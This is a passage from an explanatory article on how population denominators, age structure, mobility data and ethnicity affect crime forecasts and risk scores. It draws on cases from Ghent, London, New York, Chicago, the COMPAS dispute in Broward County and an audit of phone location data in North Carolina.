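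Recall for battery nearly quadrupled, while precision barely changed. Each model made 100 predictions. The resident model was right in 8 places, which contained 10 of the 97 incidents, and the ambient model was right in 10 places, which contained 39. The ambient model improved recall mainly by finding places with repeated incidents, which is useful to police because a patrol in such a place can address several of them. But 90 of its 100 predictions were still wrong, and people in those places would see extra police even though no battery was recorded there.

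Clustering also makes the result less certain than it would be with 97 independent incidents. If a single nightlife area had 15 of them, flagging or missing that area would change recall by 15 percentage points. The aggressive theft numbers are too small to show which model is better. The ambient model caught five of the 20 crimes and the resident model caught one. Even if they disagreed on only four crimes, two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight by chance.

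A later study of the same city and offences, *On how population-at-risk estimates influence crime rates and predictions* (2025), again found that phone counts did best, this time in monthly machine-learning forecasts. But two free datasets, GHS and WorldPop, performed comparably well. Both start from census counts and redistribute residents using data such as building locations. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require phone data or assumptions about who carries a phone.

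### Who gains and who loses

Different parts of Ghent look dangerous when crime rates are based on the people present instead of the residents. The rates below are standardised, so zero is the average across sectors and each unit above zero is one standard deviation.

| Sector | What is there | Offence | Per resident | Per person present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groothandelsmarkt | Football stadium | Battery | 8.5 | 0.08 |
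| Blaarmeersen | Sports and recreation area | Battery | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Sint-Pieters | Student quarter, nightlife | Battery | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Muidebrug | High poverty, heavy traffic | Battery | 0.23 | 3.6 |
| Kuip | City centre | Bicycle theft | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| Dampoort | Large train station | Bicycle theft | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Counting the people present moves the stadium's sector from the most extreme battery rate in the article to an average one. The new rate is a sensible measure of a spectator's risk, but people who live nearby still experience the same number of incidents. A stadium can also affect its neighbours when it is empty. *Football stadium permanent safety risk for the neighbourhood*, from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, reports that property crime around Ghent's previous stadium fell by 43% after it closed, and that thefts had been more common on days without matches. A police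 force that ranked areas by ambient rate alone could withdraw patrols from residents who need them.

Muidebrug moves the other way, from unremarkable to one of the worst sectors. Depending on what the police do there, its residents might gain protection they lacked under the old rate, or they might mainly get more stops and searches. The article gives Muidebrug identical rates for battery and for aggressive theft, so one pair is probably a copying error. Some of its rise may also come from changes elsewhere, because the rates are standardised. A few enormous rates per resident, like the stadium's, inflate the standard deviation and push every ordinary sector's standardised rate towards zero. When those enormous rates fall, the other sectors spread out.

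The article lists only sectors with an unusually high rate on at least one measure and labels just one of them as poor, so it can't show whether poor areas generally look worse under ambient rates. The Vancouver result for government assistance suggests they might, plausibly because visitors enlarge the denominators of shopping and entertainment districts, while a poor residential area may get few visitors and lose some residents during the day.

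### When to keep counting residents

Burglary of homes is the clearest case for a residential denominator, because the targets stay where they are. In *Location, Location, Location*, Vandeviver and Bernasco (2019) treated about 138,000 homes in Ghent as the possible targets when they studied how burglars choose. For example, a suburb with 4,000 residents, 1,600 homes and 32 burglaries a year would have 20 burglaries per 1,000 homes, however many people were present. If commuting reduced the average number of people present from 4,000 to 3,000, the rate per 1,000 people present would rise from 8 to 10.7, although no home would be more likely to be burgled.

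Forecasting results partly support this. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1985 study of burglary and car theft in which rates per resident consistently gave better forecasts than the alternatives. They also cite Montreal research in which the number of residents predicted burglary and domestic violence but not assaults by strangers, which the number of workers in an area strongly predicted. Andresen's better fit for breaking and entering is evidence to the contrary, but that offence can include break-ins at shops and offices.

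A forecaster doesn't have to choose one population. *Socio-economic, built environment, and mobility conditions associated with crime* (2020) warns that bias in ambient rates can mislead, and models the crime count with both populations as predictors. In logarithmic form, such a model is

ln λ = β₀ + β₁ ln R + β₂ ln A + …

One would expect β₁ to be larger than β₂ for home burglary, and smaller for street robbery. The count model still depends on accurate counts, but errors affect it differently from a crime rate. If phone data miss a fifth of the people in a poor district, its crime rate per person present comes out 25% too high. In the count model with β₂ at 0.5, the same undercount makes the forecast about 11% too low (0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.89), unless other variables make up the difference. The undercount can therefore lead to too many patrols in the district if they are assigned by crime rate,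 and too few if they are assigned by the model's forecast.

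## London and New York: crime forecasts built on phone and mobility data

*Once Upon a Crime* (Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues, 2014), an early experiment in London, used phone data that estimated both how many people were in a small area each hour and how old they were. It therefore did not have to combine a count of the people present with the ages of residents, and it is the clearest case of ambient population and age structure in one model.

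The data came from a 2013 competition that the phone company Telefónica organised with the Open Data Institute and MIT. They covered 124,119 map cells in London for three weeks between 9 December 2012 and 5 January 2013. Telefónica used phone calls and its local market share to estimate how many people were in each cell every hour. It broke each estimate down by sex, by six age bands from "up to 20" to "over 60", and by whether people were at home, at work or visiting. The researchers added 68 official statistics about the local area, such as unemployment, ethnicity and house prices.

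The model predicted whether a cell would have a high or low number of recorded crimes in January 2013. The median was five, so the researchers labelled cells with six or more crimes as high and the rest as low. A cell with six crimes therefore got the same label as the worst cell, which had 289.

They then turned the hourly estimates into about 6,000 features. For each variable, such as the number of people over 60, they calculated the mean, spread, minimum, maximum and entropy over windows of up to a day, and then how those figures varied from day to day. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread:

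H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of the total in category k. With four categories, an even split gives an entropy of 1.39, while a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives 0.17.

The researchers set aside a random 20% of the cells for testing. On the other 80%, they ranked the features by how well each helped separate high-crime cells from low-crime ones, and kept 68. The best model they tried was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote.

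| Inputs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the larger class) | 53.15% | 0 |
| Area statistics | 62.18% | 0.575 |
| Phone data | 68.37% | 0.654 |
| Both | 69.54% | 0.672 |

Phone data predicted crime clearly better than area statistics did. Adding the area statistics to the phone data raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The paper describes the larger class as the high-crime cells, which is probably a mistake, because no more than half of the cells can be above the median, and a rule that always predicted "high" would not have an F1 of zero. If the larger class is the low-crime cells, the combined model's accuracy and F1 imply a false negative rate of about 33% and a false positive rate of about 28%.

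### Which features mattered in London

The 20 most important features all came from the phone data. Eleven described the share of people at home and nine described the ages of the people present. Neither the total number of people present nor gender was among the 20.

The nine age features don't fit the age–crime curve well. None of them concerns people aged 21 to 30, the band that contains much of the usual peak in violent offending. Four concern people up to 20, a band that includes babies, and the single most important feature concerns people over 60. Nearly all the features measure how an age group's presence varies over time, not how large the group is. A cell where the number of under-20s changes sharply during the day may contain a school, so the age features probably indicated what kind of place each cell was. The importance scores also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered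 the prediction.

The 68 features kept in the final model included six area statistics, among them the share of working-age people claiming out-of-work benefits and three measures of migration. The model therefore used direct information about poverty and a very close proxy for ethnicity, although this information added little accuracy.

### Why 70% accuracy was not a forecast

*Once Upon a Crime* describes its task as predicting crime in the next month, but the phone data run five days into January, the month being predicted. More importantly, the model was trained on January crimes in 80% of the cells and tested on January crimes in the rest. This is closer to filling gaps in a map than to forecasting. It is also easier, because one phone tower can serve several neighbouring cells. A random split puts some of those neighbours in the training set and others in the test set, so a test cell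 may look almost the same as a training cell.

The lowest crime count in the data is one, which suggests that the researchers left out every cell without a recorded crime. A police force would not know in advance which cells those would be. The published confidence intervals imply a test set of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 cells, so the full sample was perhaps a fifth of London's cells or less.

The comparison with area statistics may be unfair too. According to one passage in the paper, the area-only model used the six statistics left after selection, compared with 62 phone features, but another passage gives the models the same number of variables. The researchers also never compared their model with a map of past crime, even though the competition supplied the December records. They argue that a model that doesn't use crime history can assess areas that have none. That is a real advantage, but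 most police forces have that history and would want to know whether phone data improve on it.

### New York: the gain for each offence

The London forecast used a single label for all crime, so it also doesn't show which offences are easier to predict with mobility data. *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction* (Kadar and Pletikosa, 2018) modelled five offences separately, predicting the yearly count of each in New York's 2,154 usable census tracts.

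Their basic model used census data, including population, poverty, renting, and the shares of Black and Hispanic residents. Age appeared only as an index of how varied residents' ages were, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a young population. They then added more than 270,000 venues from Foursquare, an app whose users "check in" at places they visit, along with over 122 million check-ins, turnstile counts from 455 subway stations, and more than 340 million taxi rides.

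In the first test, the model was trained on 80% of the tracts and predicted crime in the rest. In the second, it was trained on 2014 data and predicted 2015 crime in the same tracts. The table gives the best R² from three machine-learning methods. R² is the share of the variation in (log) crime counts that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

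| Offence, 2015 | Other tracts: census | Other tracts: census and venue counts | Other tracts: all data | Next year: census | Next year: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Grand larceny | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Robbery | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Assault | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Burglary | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
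| Vehicle theft | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

In tracts the model had not been trained on, the extra data helped most with grand larceny, which includes pickpocketing and thefts above a certain value. They helped much less with burglary and vehicle theft, which target buildings and cars. Forecasts improved most in parks, in shopping and entertainment areas, and at airports, where a census counts few or no residents.

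Most of the gain came from counting venues. Venue counts alone accounted for 35 of the 41 percentage points for grand larceny and all ten for assault. A list of shops and restaurants is much cheaper than data on people's movements and raises fewer privacy problems. Similarly, in the Ghent forecasts, free population grids did about as well as phone counts.

However, the results may slightly overstate how well venue counts predict crime. Kadar and Pletikosa found the venues by searching Foursquare around the location of every recorded crime, so places with more crime got more searches. They also collected the data in June 2016, after the crimes they were predicting.

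The gains shrink when the model predicts the next year's crime in the same tracts, to nine points for grand larceny and between one and four for the other offences. A tract's crime level changes little from year to year, so a model trained on the same tracts can do well with census data alone. Repeating the 2014 count might have done as well, but the study doesn't report that comparison. This second test is the relevant one for a police force with good records of its own city, while the first matters more to a planner estimating how a new shopping district might affect crime.

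Kadar and Pletikosa acknowledge that race was among their inputs and suggest that using mobility data alone could be a step towards fairness. For grand larceny, this would lose little accuracy, since the mobility model's R² was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the census model. But the mobility model was less accurate than the census model for assault (0.27 against 0.48) and robbery (0.23 against 0.40). Dropping the census data also does not guarantee fairness, because Foursquare's users tend to be younger, wealthier and better educated than the population, and movement data can still act as a proxy for race.

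### What newer models have added

Both experiments predicted crime for a month or a year, which is too coarse to plan a patrol shift, and they mostly summarised movement as fixed totals. In *Leveraging Mobility Flows from Location Technology Platforms to Test Crime Pattern Theory*, Kadar, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier work for relying on aggregated visitor statistics and used visitor flows instead.

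In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) made much more detailed forecasts, predicting crime 12 hours ahead in cells of 0.2 square kilometres. They used data from 2019 to 2023 for Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Their neural network takes a sequence of maps as input and learns how patterns move through space and time. It performed best in all four cities when it had crime history, mobility and sociodemographic data together.

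Mobility data helped more when the model used only the last two days of data than when it used the last fourteen. A longer crime history probably already reflects much of people's regular movement. With all the data included, fourteen days worked better for violent crime and two days for property crime.

More detailed data haven't produced a formula that works in every city. FBK's *Crime in large cities* summarizes research on four large cities. It reports that the links between crime, social conditions and mobility differ so much between cities that it is very difficult to make universal recommendations. FBK is an Italian institute that also took part in the London experiment. A model fitted in Chicago should therefore be tested again before anyone uses it in London.

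### Do more visitors cause more crime?

A forecast can be accurate without identifying causes, but a city that wants to reduce crime needs to know how changing the number of visitors would affect it. Vachuska (2025), in *Urban mobility and crime*, tried to measure this effect in New York with phone location data for 2019. The study follows small census areas (block groups) day by day, which gives about 2.35 million observations. Most areas have no crime of a given type on a given day, so each outcome is whether police recorded at least one.

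Vachuska first used fixed effects. With i for the area and t for the day, the model is

crime_it = β ln(visitors_it) + a_i + d_t + error

The term a_i accounts for everything about an area that stays the same all year, such as its housing or its subway station. The term d_t accounts for whatever affects the whole city on one day, such as a holiday. With both terms included, the model measures whether an area is more likely than usual to have a crime on days when it has more visitors than usual.

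More visitors were associated with a higher chance of recorded petit larceny, misdemeanour assault, felony assault, murder, traffic violations and crime overall, but not impaired driving. For crime overall, β was 0.021, so 10% more visitors went with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in the chance of at least one recorded crime. This effect is small. With so many observations, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, and the coefficient for murder rounds to 0.000.

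Fixed effects cannot control for factors that change in one area on one day. A street festival, for example, might bring visitors, alcohol and extra police at once. If the alcohol leads to fights and the extra police record traffic violations that would otherwise have been missed, the model will attribute both to the number of visitors.

To get around this, Vachuska used an instrument, meaning something that changes the number of visitors but has no other connection with crime. The instrument was whether construction work had closed a street in the area that day. With a yes-or-no instrument like this, the estimate amounts to

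β = (change in crime when a street closes) / (change in ln(visitors) when a street closes)

after allowing for the same fixed effects. If a closure affects crime only by keeping visitors away, the festival problem disappears, because nobody schedules roadworks according to how many fights there will be.

None of the seven effects was significant with this method. For all crimes, the estimate was −0.149 with a standard error of 0.235, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to +0.31. That interval includes zero, the earlier estimate of 0.021, and effects more than ten times as large as that estimate in either direction. The result is therefore too imprecise to show whether visitors have an effect.

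The estimate with the instrument is imprecise because closures are only weakly related to visitor numbers. The first-stage F-statistic, which tests for this relation, was 58. That easily passes the usual test of an instrument's strength, but with 2.35 million observations, even a very weak relation can pass. An F of 58 implies that closures explain only about 0.0025% of the variation in visitors that remains after the fixed effects. As a rough rule, an instrument multiplies the standard error by one over the square root of that share, which here is about 200. The fixed-effects estimate had a standard error of 0.001, so the expected standard error with the instrument is about 0.2, close to the reported 0.235. Detecting an effect of 0.021 reliably would take roughly a thousand times as much data.

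Vachuska also used the Wu–Hausman test to check whether the two methods disagree, found no significant disagreement, and took this as suggestive support for the fixed-effects result. The support is weak because an estimate this noisy would be hard to distinguish from almost any other. The instrument may also be flawed because, as Vachuska notes, closures can disrupt police patrols and deliveries to shops, and either could change recorded crime without any change in visitors.

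Better evidence comes from Chicago, where Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet (2025), in *Ambient Density and Urban Crime*, used about two years of hourly smartphone data and two instruments. The first uses differences in when visitors from different places come and where in the city they go. The second uses temporary closures of stations on the city's elevated railway. Both gave similar results. Using the first, 1% more people in a neighbourhood raised the number of recorded assaults and batteries by 0.63% but lowered each person's risk by 0.37%. For robbery and street theft, the number rose by 0.75% and the risk fell by 0.25%.

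These figures support the sign of the fixed-effects result in New York, but they also show how it can be misread. A forecaster would correctly predict more crimes on busy days, but a city that responded by keeping people away would make the neighbourhood more dangerous for everyone still there, even as the number of crimes fell. The Chicago estimates also give a reason not to use the number of people present as an offset, since crime rose less than proportionally with it.

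Vachuska advises great caution in using visitor data for predictive policing because the association may be spurious. A spurious association is less of a problem for the forecast itself, as long as it holds on new data, but it becomes a serious problem once the police act on the forecast, because extra patrols can change both crime and what gets recorded.

### Residents and visitors

A count of the people present does not distinguish residents from tourists, although they probably differ as guardians and as targets. The purpose of a visit also seems to matter. In *Daily crime flows within a city*, the number of property crimes in an area had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of visitors who came for work, 0.80 with those who came for recreation and 0.66 with those who came to shop. Dividing both crimes and visitors by the number of residents raised the correlations to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86.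 Part of that rise probably comes from the shared denominator, because an area with very few residents will have high rates of both.

Olga Semukhina, Junghwan Bae, Stan Korotchenko and Christopher Copeland study the mix of residents and visitors directly. Tarleton State University's *Human Mobility & Crime* describes their project, which produced three articles in 2025. One groups neighbourhoods by their patterns of movement and tests whether the groups help explain crime. Another follows the ratio of residents to visitors through the day, especially in the hours after work.

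The third paper, *Resident Presence and Burglary* (Bae, Korotchenko and colleagues, 2025), used phone counts for every two-hour period to test whether residents deter burglars by being at home. The deterrent effect varied significantly with the time of day and between weekdays and weekends. This makes sense if a resident who is awake at noon is a better guardian than one who is asleep at 3 a.m. Because of this variation, a daily average of people present would obscure the effect.

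*Disentangling the impacts of collective mobility of residents and non-residents on burglary* uses daily GPS patterns from London in 2020 and 2021 to separate residents from non-residents. The number of non-residents and the time residents spent at home influenced the model's burglary predictions more than how far residents travelled. Lockdowns kept people at home for parts of those two years, so the pattern may not hold in normal times.

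The simplest way for a forecaster to use this research is to replace the single ambient count with two, one for residents who are present and one for visitors. The logarithmic form of the burglary model from the Ghent example would then have a separate coefficient for each count, and these coefficients could differ by hour.

### Age and population among the UK's 49 predictors

The UK government's review of such variables, *The predictors of police demand* (July 2026), covers 62 papers, nearly all from 2011 to 2021, and finds 49 predictors of crime and other police work. It rates the evidence for each as good, fair or low, based on how many analyses exist and how many were significant. A predictor can therefore have "good" evidence even if the studies disagree about its direction.

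There is good evidence on how the shares of people aged 15 to 24 and 16 to 29 relate to crime, but the results conflict. One study associated a larger share of 15- to 24-year-olds with more robbery, and another associated it with less. For burglary, one study found that a 1% rise in people aged 16 to 29 was associated with a 0.19% fall across England, but a later study by the same researcher found a 2% rise in both London and South Yorkshire. A single national coefficient for "percent young" therefore looks no more reliable in England than in the United States.

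Total population also has good evidence, with more consistent results. Larger resident populations were generally associated with more burglary, robbery and vehicle crime, though one study found less violence. The review has much less evidence on the number of people present in an area. It cites Malleson and Andresen's finding on workday population and theft, and one study of the ambient population around a football stadium, which it classes under major sporting events. That study found more theft, criminal damage and violence when more people were nearby, and the link was usually stronger on match days.

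The review lists "population at risk" as a predictor with low evidence, based on a single study of road casualties, not crime. That study weighted each district's residents by the national casualty rates for their age and sex, which combines population and age structure in a single number. The same calculation would work for crime if an analyst had reliable rates by age for each offence and, for offences against people on the street, the ages of those present.

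## Broward County, Florida: how a rule based on age alone produces a racial gap

The best-known dispute over age and race in crime prediction concerns COMPAS, a set of risk scores for individual defendants that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

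ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and checked whether each of 7,214 defendants was charged with a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
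| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe defended the scores as unbiased because they were about equally accurate for both groups, as the last row suggests. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants the software wrongly classified as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it inflates the last row, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. With the corrected reoffending rate, that share would be about 52% overall instead of 61%.

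Age predicted the scores more strongly than any other factor ProPublica tested. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to score 5 or more as those aged 25 to 45, after controlling for race, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. The investigation opens with an 18-year-old Black woman who scored 8 and a 41-year-old white man who scored 3, although he had served five years for armed robbery and she had only juvenile misdemeanours. Their ages probably explain some of the difference in scores.

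### A rule with one input

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, applied ProPublica's test to a much simpler model, which predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. The model's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The model fails the test because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants.

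The gaps for COMPAS were about 20 points, so age alone produces roughly half of the disparity that ProPublica found. According to the paper's abstract, the age rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the paper's own comparison shows a larger gap for COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues say a simple model needs both age and the number of prior offences to match COMPAS.

A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose that 60% of people under 25 reoffend and 30% of older people do, in both of two groups. The only difference is that 40% of group A is under 25, compared with 20% of group B. A rule that flags everyone under 25 then has these results:

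| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (flagged), reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Under 25 (flagged), do not reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| 25 or over, reoffend | 180 | 240 |
| 25 or over, do not reoffend | 420 | 560 |
| False positive rate | 160/580 = 27.6% | 80/640 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 180/420 = 42.9% | 240/360 = 66.7% |

People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, though the groups do not differ at any age. The rule also passes Northpointe's test, since 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

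With s for the share of a group under 25, and p_y and p_o for the reoffending rates of younger and older people, the false positive rate (FPR) satisfies

FPR / (1 − FPR) = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − p_y) / (1 − p_o)]

The second factor is the same for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the first. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well age predicts reoffending. If age were unrelated to reoffending, the second factor would be one and the false positive rates would be 40% and 20%, a wider gap than before. Both a useful age rule and a useless one would fail this test, though the useless one would do worse.

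### Did COMPAS depend on race beyond age?

ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending constant. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The published regression sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so Rudin and colleagues are wrong to object that it assumed a straight-line effect of age.

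A version of the objection still holds. The median Black defendant, at 27, and the median white defendant, at 33, are both in the middle age band, so the regression treats them as the same age, although COMPAS apparently added more points for age at 27 than at 33. Rudin and colleagues estimated the COMPAS age term by finding the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. Up to about 33, that minimum fell by 0.056 points per year of age, or by about 0.34 points between 27 and 33. The regression could easily have attributed some of this difference to race.

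After subtracting the age term, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race only slightly reduced the typical error of their most accurate model, from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had no data on the questions about jobs, education and drug use, and only Northpointe could check their reconstruction. Their evidence casts doubt on the 45% figure but doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

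### From defendants to districts

The same arithmetic matters for places wherever ethnic groups differ in age, and they differ widely in England and Wales. The UK government's *Age groups* gives a median age of 40 for the whole population in the 2021 census, 43 for white ethnic groups and 19 for mixed ethnic groups. *Ethnic group by age and sex, England and Wales* (2023), from the national statistics office (ONS), reports medians for 19 groups, ranging from 16 for people of mixed White and Asian or mixed White and Black African background to 54 for White Irish people. The Centre for Ageing Better, a UK charity, notes that most minority groups have a younger age profile than the White British population, but that the White Irish and Black Caribbean groups are exceptions.

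A low median age does not guarantee a high share of people aged 15 to 24, either. If half of a group is under 16, much of it is too young to fall in that range. A developer therefore has to compare ethnic groups using the exact age band in the model.

The U.S. median age was 39.4 in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026), and county medians ranged from 22.1 to 70.1. The places with the most children included Texas counties along the Mexican border, where most residents are Hispanic, but the share of people aged 18 to 24 was often highest in counties with large universities or military bases. In some counties, the share of children may therefore be a proxy for ethnicity, while the share of young adults may mostly reflect the number of students or soldiers. A developer could check this with the release's county estimates by age,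 race and Hispanic origin.

Students can hide the link between age and ethnicity without removing it. Suppose that 20% of group A and 10% of group B are aged 15 to 24 in every district. A district's young share is then 10% plus a tenth of group A's percentage of the population, so a young share of 18% means that 80% of residents belong to group A. A university would disrupt this relation by adding young residents. But a model that also includes the number of students can subtract their effect and recover the ethnic pattern.

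Unlike COMPAS, which scores individuals, an area forecast flags a whole district, including residents who are 50 or 80. A rule based on an individual's age flags only the young, and the weight COMPAS gives to age benefited older Black defendants in Broward County. Older residents of a young district don't benefit in this way, because they get the same extra patrols as everyone else there.

Segregation can therefore make an area rule much more unequal than a rule for individuals. Take two districts of 10,000 people with the age shares above. Group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, so 18% of residents are aged 15 to 24 in North and 12% in South. Flagging individuals in that age band would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Flagging districts with more than 15% of residents in the band would flag only North, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live. Group A would then be flagged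 at four times group B's rate, rather than twice, and 8,200 of the 10,000 people in the flagged district would be outside the age band.

The consequences differ too. A high COMPAS score could help keep someone in jail, whereas a patrol might protect residents, stop and search them, or both. False positive rates for map cells are also calculated over places rather than people, so they don't measure how many members of each group live in wrongly flagged cells.

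### Is age a fair input?

Rudin and colleagues argue that using age is justified because it predicts reoffending well and has no direct causal relationship with race. They add that ProPublica's own regression controlled for age, which implies that the reporters would have accepted a score that depended only on age and criminal history. They doubt that any useful predictors would remain without those two, and judges might go back to relying on their own judgement, which can also be biased and is harder to inspect. They suggest that one could call a model fair if its error rates are equal for Black and white defendants of the same age. The age-only rule passes that test automatically because it treats everyone of the same age alike.

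But they also point out the problem with this definition, which is that any policy aimed at young people falls disproportionately on Black Americans. Detention harms a person who would not have reoffended, whether or not race caused the error. On this view, a racially neutral explanation of the gap does not justify it. Any justification would have to come from the crimes the rule prevents, compared with those a less unequal rule could prevent.

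The causal argument also has a weak point. Race does not cause a person's age, but it may affect who is arrested at a given age, and only people who had been arrested got a COMPAS score. If police were quicker to arrest Black teenagers than white teenagers for the same behaviour, that alone would make the Black defendants in the data younger. The Broward figures can't show how much of the six-year difference in median age arose this way. The argument is weaker still for districts, because race has often affected where people could afford or were allowed to live, and this affects a district's age structure.

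The case for using age also depends on whether age still predicts crime, and the American age–crime curve has flattened. Rudin, Wang and Coker warn in their reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that a score that falls steadily with age may no longer be correct in many parts of the country. If the youngest adults are no longer the riskiest, the rule imposes the same unequal burden with less benefit.

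### Dropping zip code but keeping age

Developers have to decide which predictors to allow. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain their choices unusually clearly in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021). They had data on 300,000 people arraigned in a large American city. At an arraignment, a magistrate reads the charges and decides on release. Their algorithm predicted whether a person would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of release.

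They excluded race and several variables that people involved in the system might consider biased. They removed zip code because it usually revealed a defendant's race, and juvenile records because poor judgement and impulsiveness are common among the young and don't necessarily indicate long-term criminality. They also removed arrests for minor offences, over which police have more discretion. They kept age and the age at which a person was first charged as an adult.

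The reason for dropping juvenile records also seems to apply to age. If youthful impulsiveness passes, it is odd to disregard what people did at 16 but raise their score for being 19. One answer is that the forecast covers only the next 21 months, when a 19-year-old may still be impulsive. That is a good defence of using age as a short-term predictor, but it also supports using a recent juvenile record.

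These exclusions did not remove the racial gap. Berk and colleagues trained the algorithm only on white defendants, so it could not learn any difference between the groups. It still predicted violence for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of white defendants, while 11% and 7.5% were actually arrested for violence. It overpredicted for both groups because the researchers counted a missed violent arrest as eight times worse than a false alarm. Berk and Kuchibhotla found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants in an earlier analysis of the same data, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021). Age, age at first charge and the number of prior arrests for violence accounted for about 75% of the model's fit.

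Berk and colleagues then adjusted the predictors themselves, including age. Their method, optimal transport, replaces each Black defendant's characteristics with a similar combination found among white defendants. It changes the characteristics as little as possible while making the two groups' overall distributions match. In their example, an 18-year-old with three previous robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might be scored as a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. After this adjustment, Black and white defendants had almost identical distributions of ages and forecasts.

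This adjustment is a compromise between the two views of age. The algorithm can use age to distinguish between members of the same group, but age differences between the groups no longer affect the results. But the adjustment uses each defendant's race explicitly, which could lead to a constitutional challenge, and Berk and Kuchibhotla concede that such corrections may underestimate Black defendants' actual chance of arrest.

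A developer of an area model could adjust age structure in a similar way, but could not copy the decision to drop zip code. Such a model predicts where crime will occur, so its forecasts would still differ between neighbourhoods with different ethnic make-ups even if it used no population data.

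## North Carolina: who is missing from phone location data

Age and ethnicity can also affect a crime forecast through errors in the population count. Phone data count only people whose phones send their location to the company that supplies the data. If some groups share their location less than others, the places they visit will look emptier than they are. This is hard to check because researchers rarely have a true count of the people at a given place, let alone their ages and ethnicities.

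Elections are an exception, because American voter files record who turned out, along with each voter's age and race. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used these files to check data from SafeGraph, a company that covers about 47 million devices in the United States. SafeGraph collects the data from apps whose users have agreed to share their location, but doesn't disclose which apps. It publishes hourly visit counts for over six million places, such as shops, parks and churches. Public agencies' reliance on the data during the pandemic prompted the audit. A crime model discussed later, which covers four US cities, also uses SafeGraph data.

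### Checking phone counts against voters

The researchers matched 539,607 people who voted in person on election day in November 2018 to 558 polling places in North Carolina. For each place they calculated coverage, the share of the people truly present whom the dataset captures:

coverage = (S − Z) / V

Here S is the phone traffic on election day, V is the number of voters, and Z is the ordinary traffic, estimated as the average of the day before and the day after. The subtraction is necessary because community centres and churches have other visitors too. Suppose SafeGraph recorded 40 devices at a church on election day, 25 the day before and 15 the day after. Ordinary traffic averages 20 devices, which leaves 20 extra on election day, and if 1,000 people voted there, coverage was 2%.

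The subtraction could create a false age gap. If younger people tend to vote in busy community centres and older people in quiet fire stations, errors in estimating ordinary traffic would vary with voters' ages. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November, but kept the voter numbers and demographics from election day. A correlation caused by a permanent feature of the buildings should appear on those days too.

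Extra phone traffic and turnout had a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean that polling places ranked in the same order on both. The election was clearly visible in the phone data, but the data were a poor measure of turnout at any one place. Places with about 20 extra devices had anywhere from 300 to 2,300 voters. The typical error (root mean square) was 1,375 voters, which was more than the average turnout of 967 per place.

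Coverage fell as the share of voters over 65 rose (a rank correlation of −0.14) and as the non-white share rose (−0.11). Both correlations were more negative on election day than on any of the 40 placebo days, which gives a p-value of 1/41, or about 0.024. They are still weak, and age and race together explain only about 4% of the variation in coverage, so other errors matter far more at a single polling place. But demographic errors don't cancel out over many polling places, as random errors tend to.

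To show the consequences, Coston and colleagues split the places at the median for age and for race, then asked what would happen if an agency handed out supplies, such as masks, in proportion to phone traffic.

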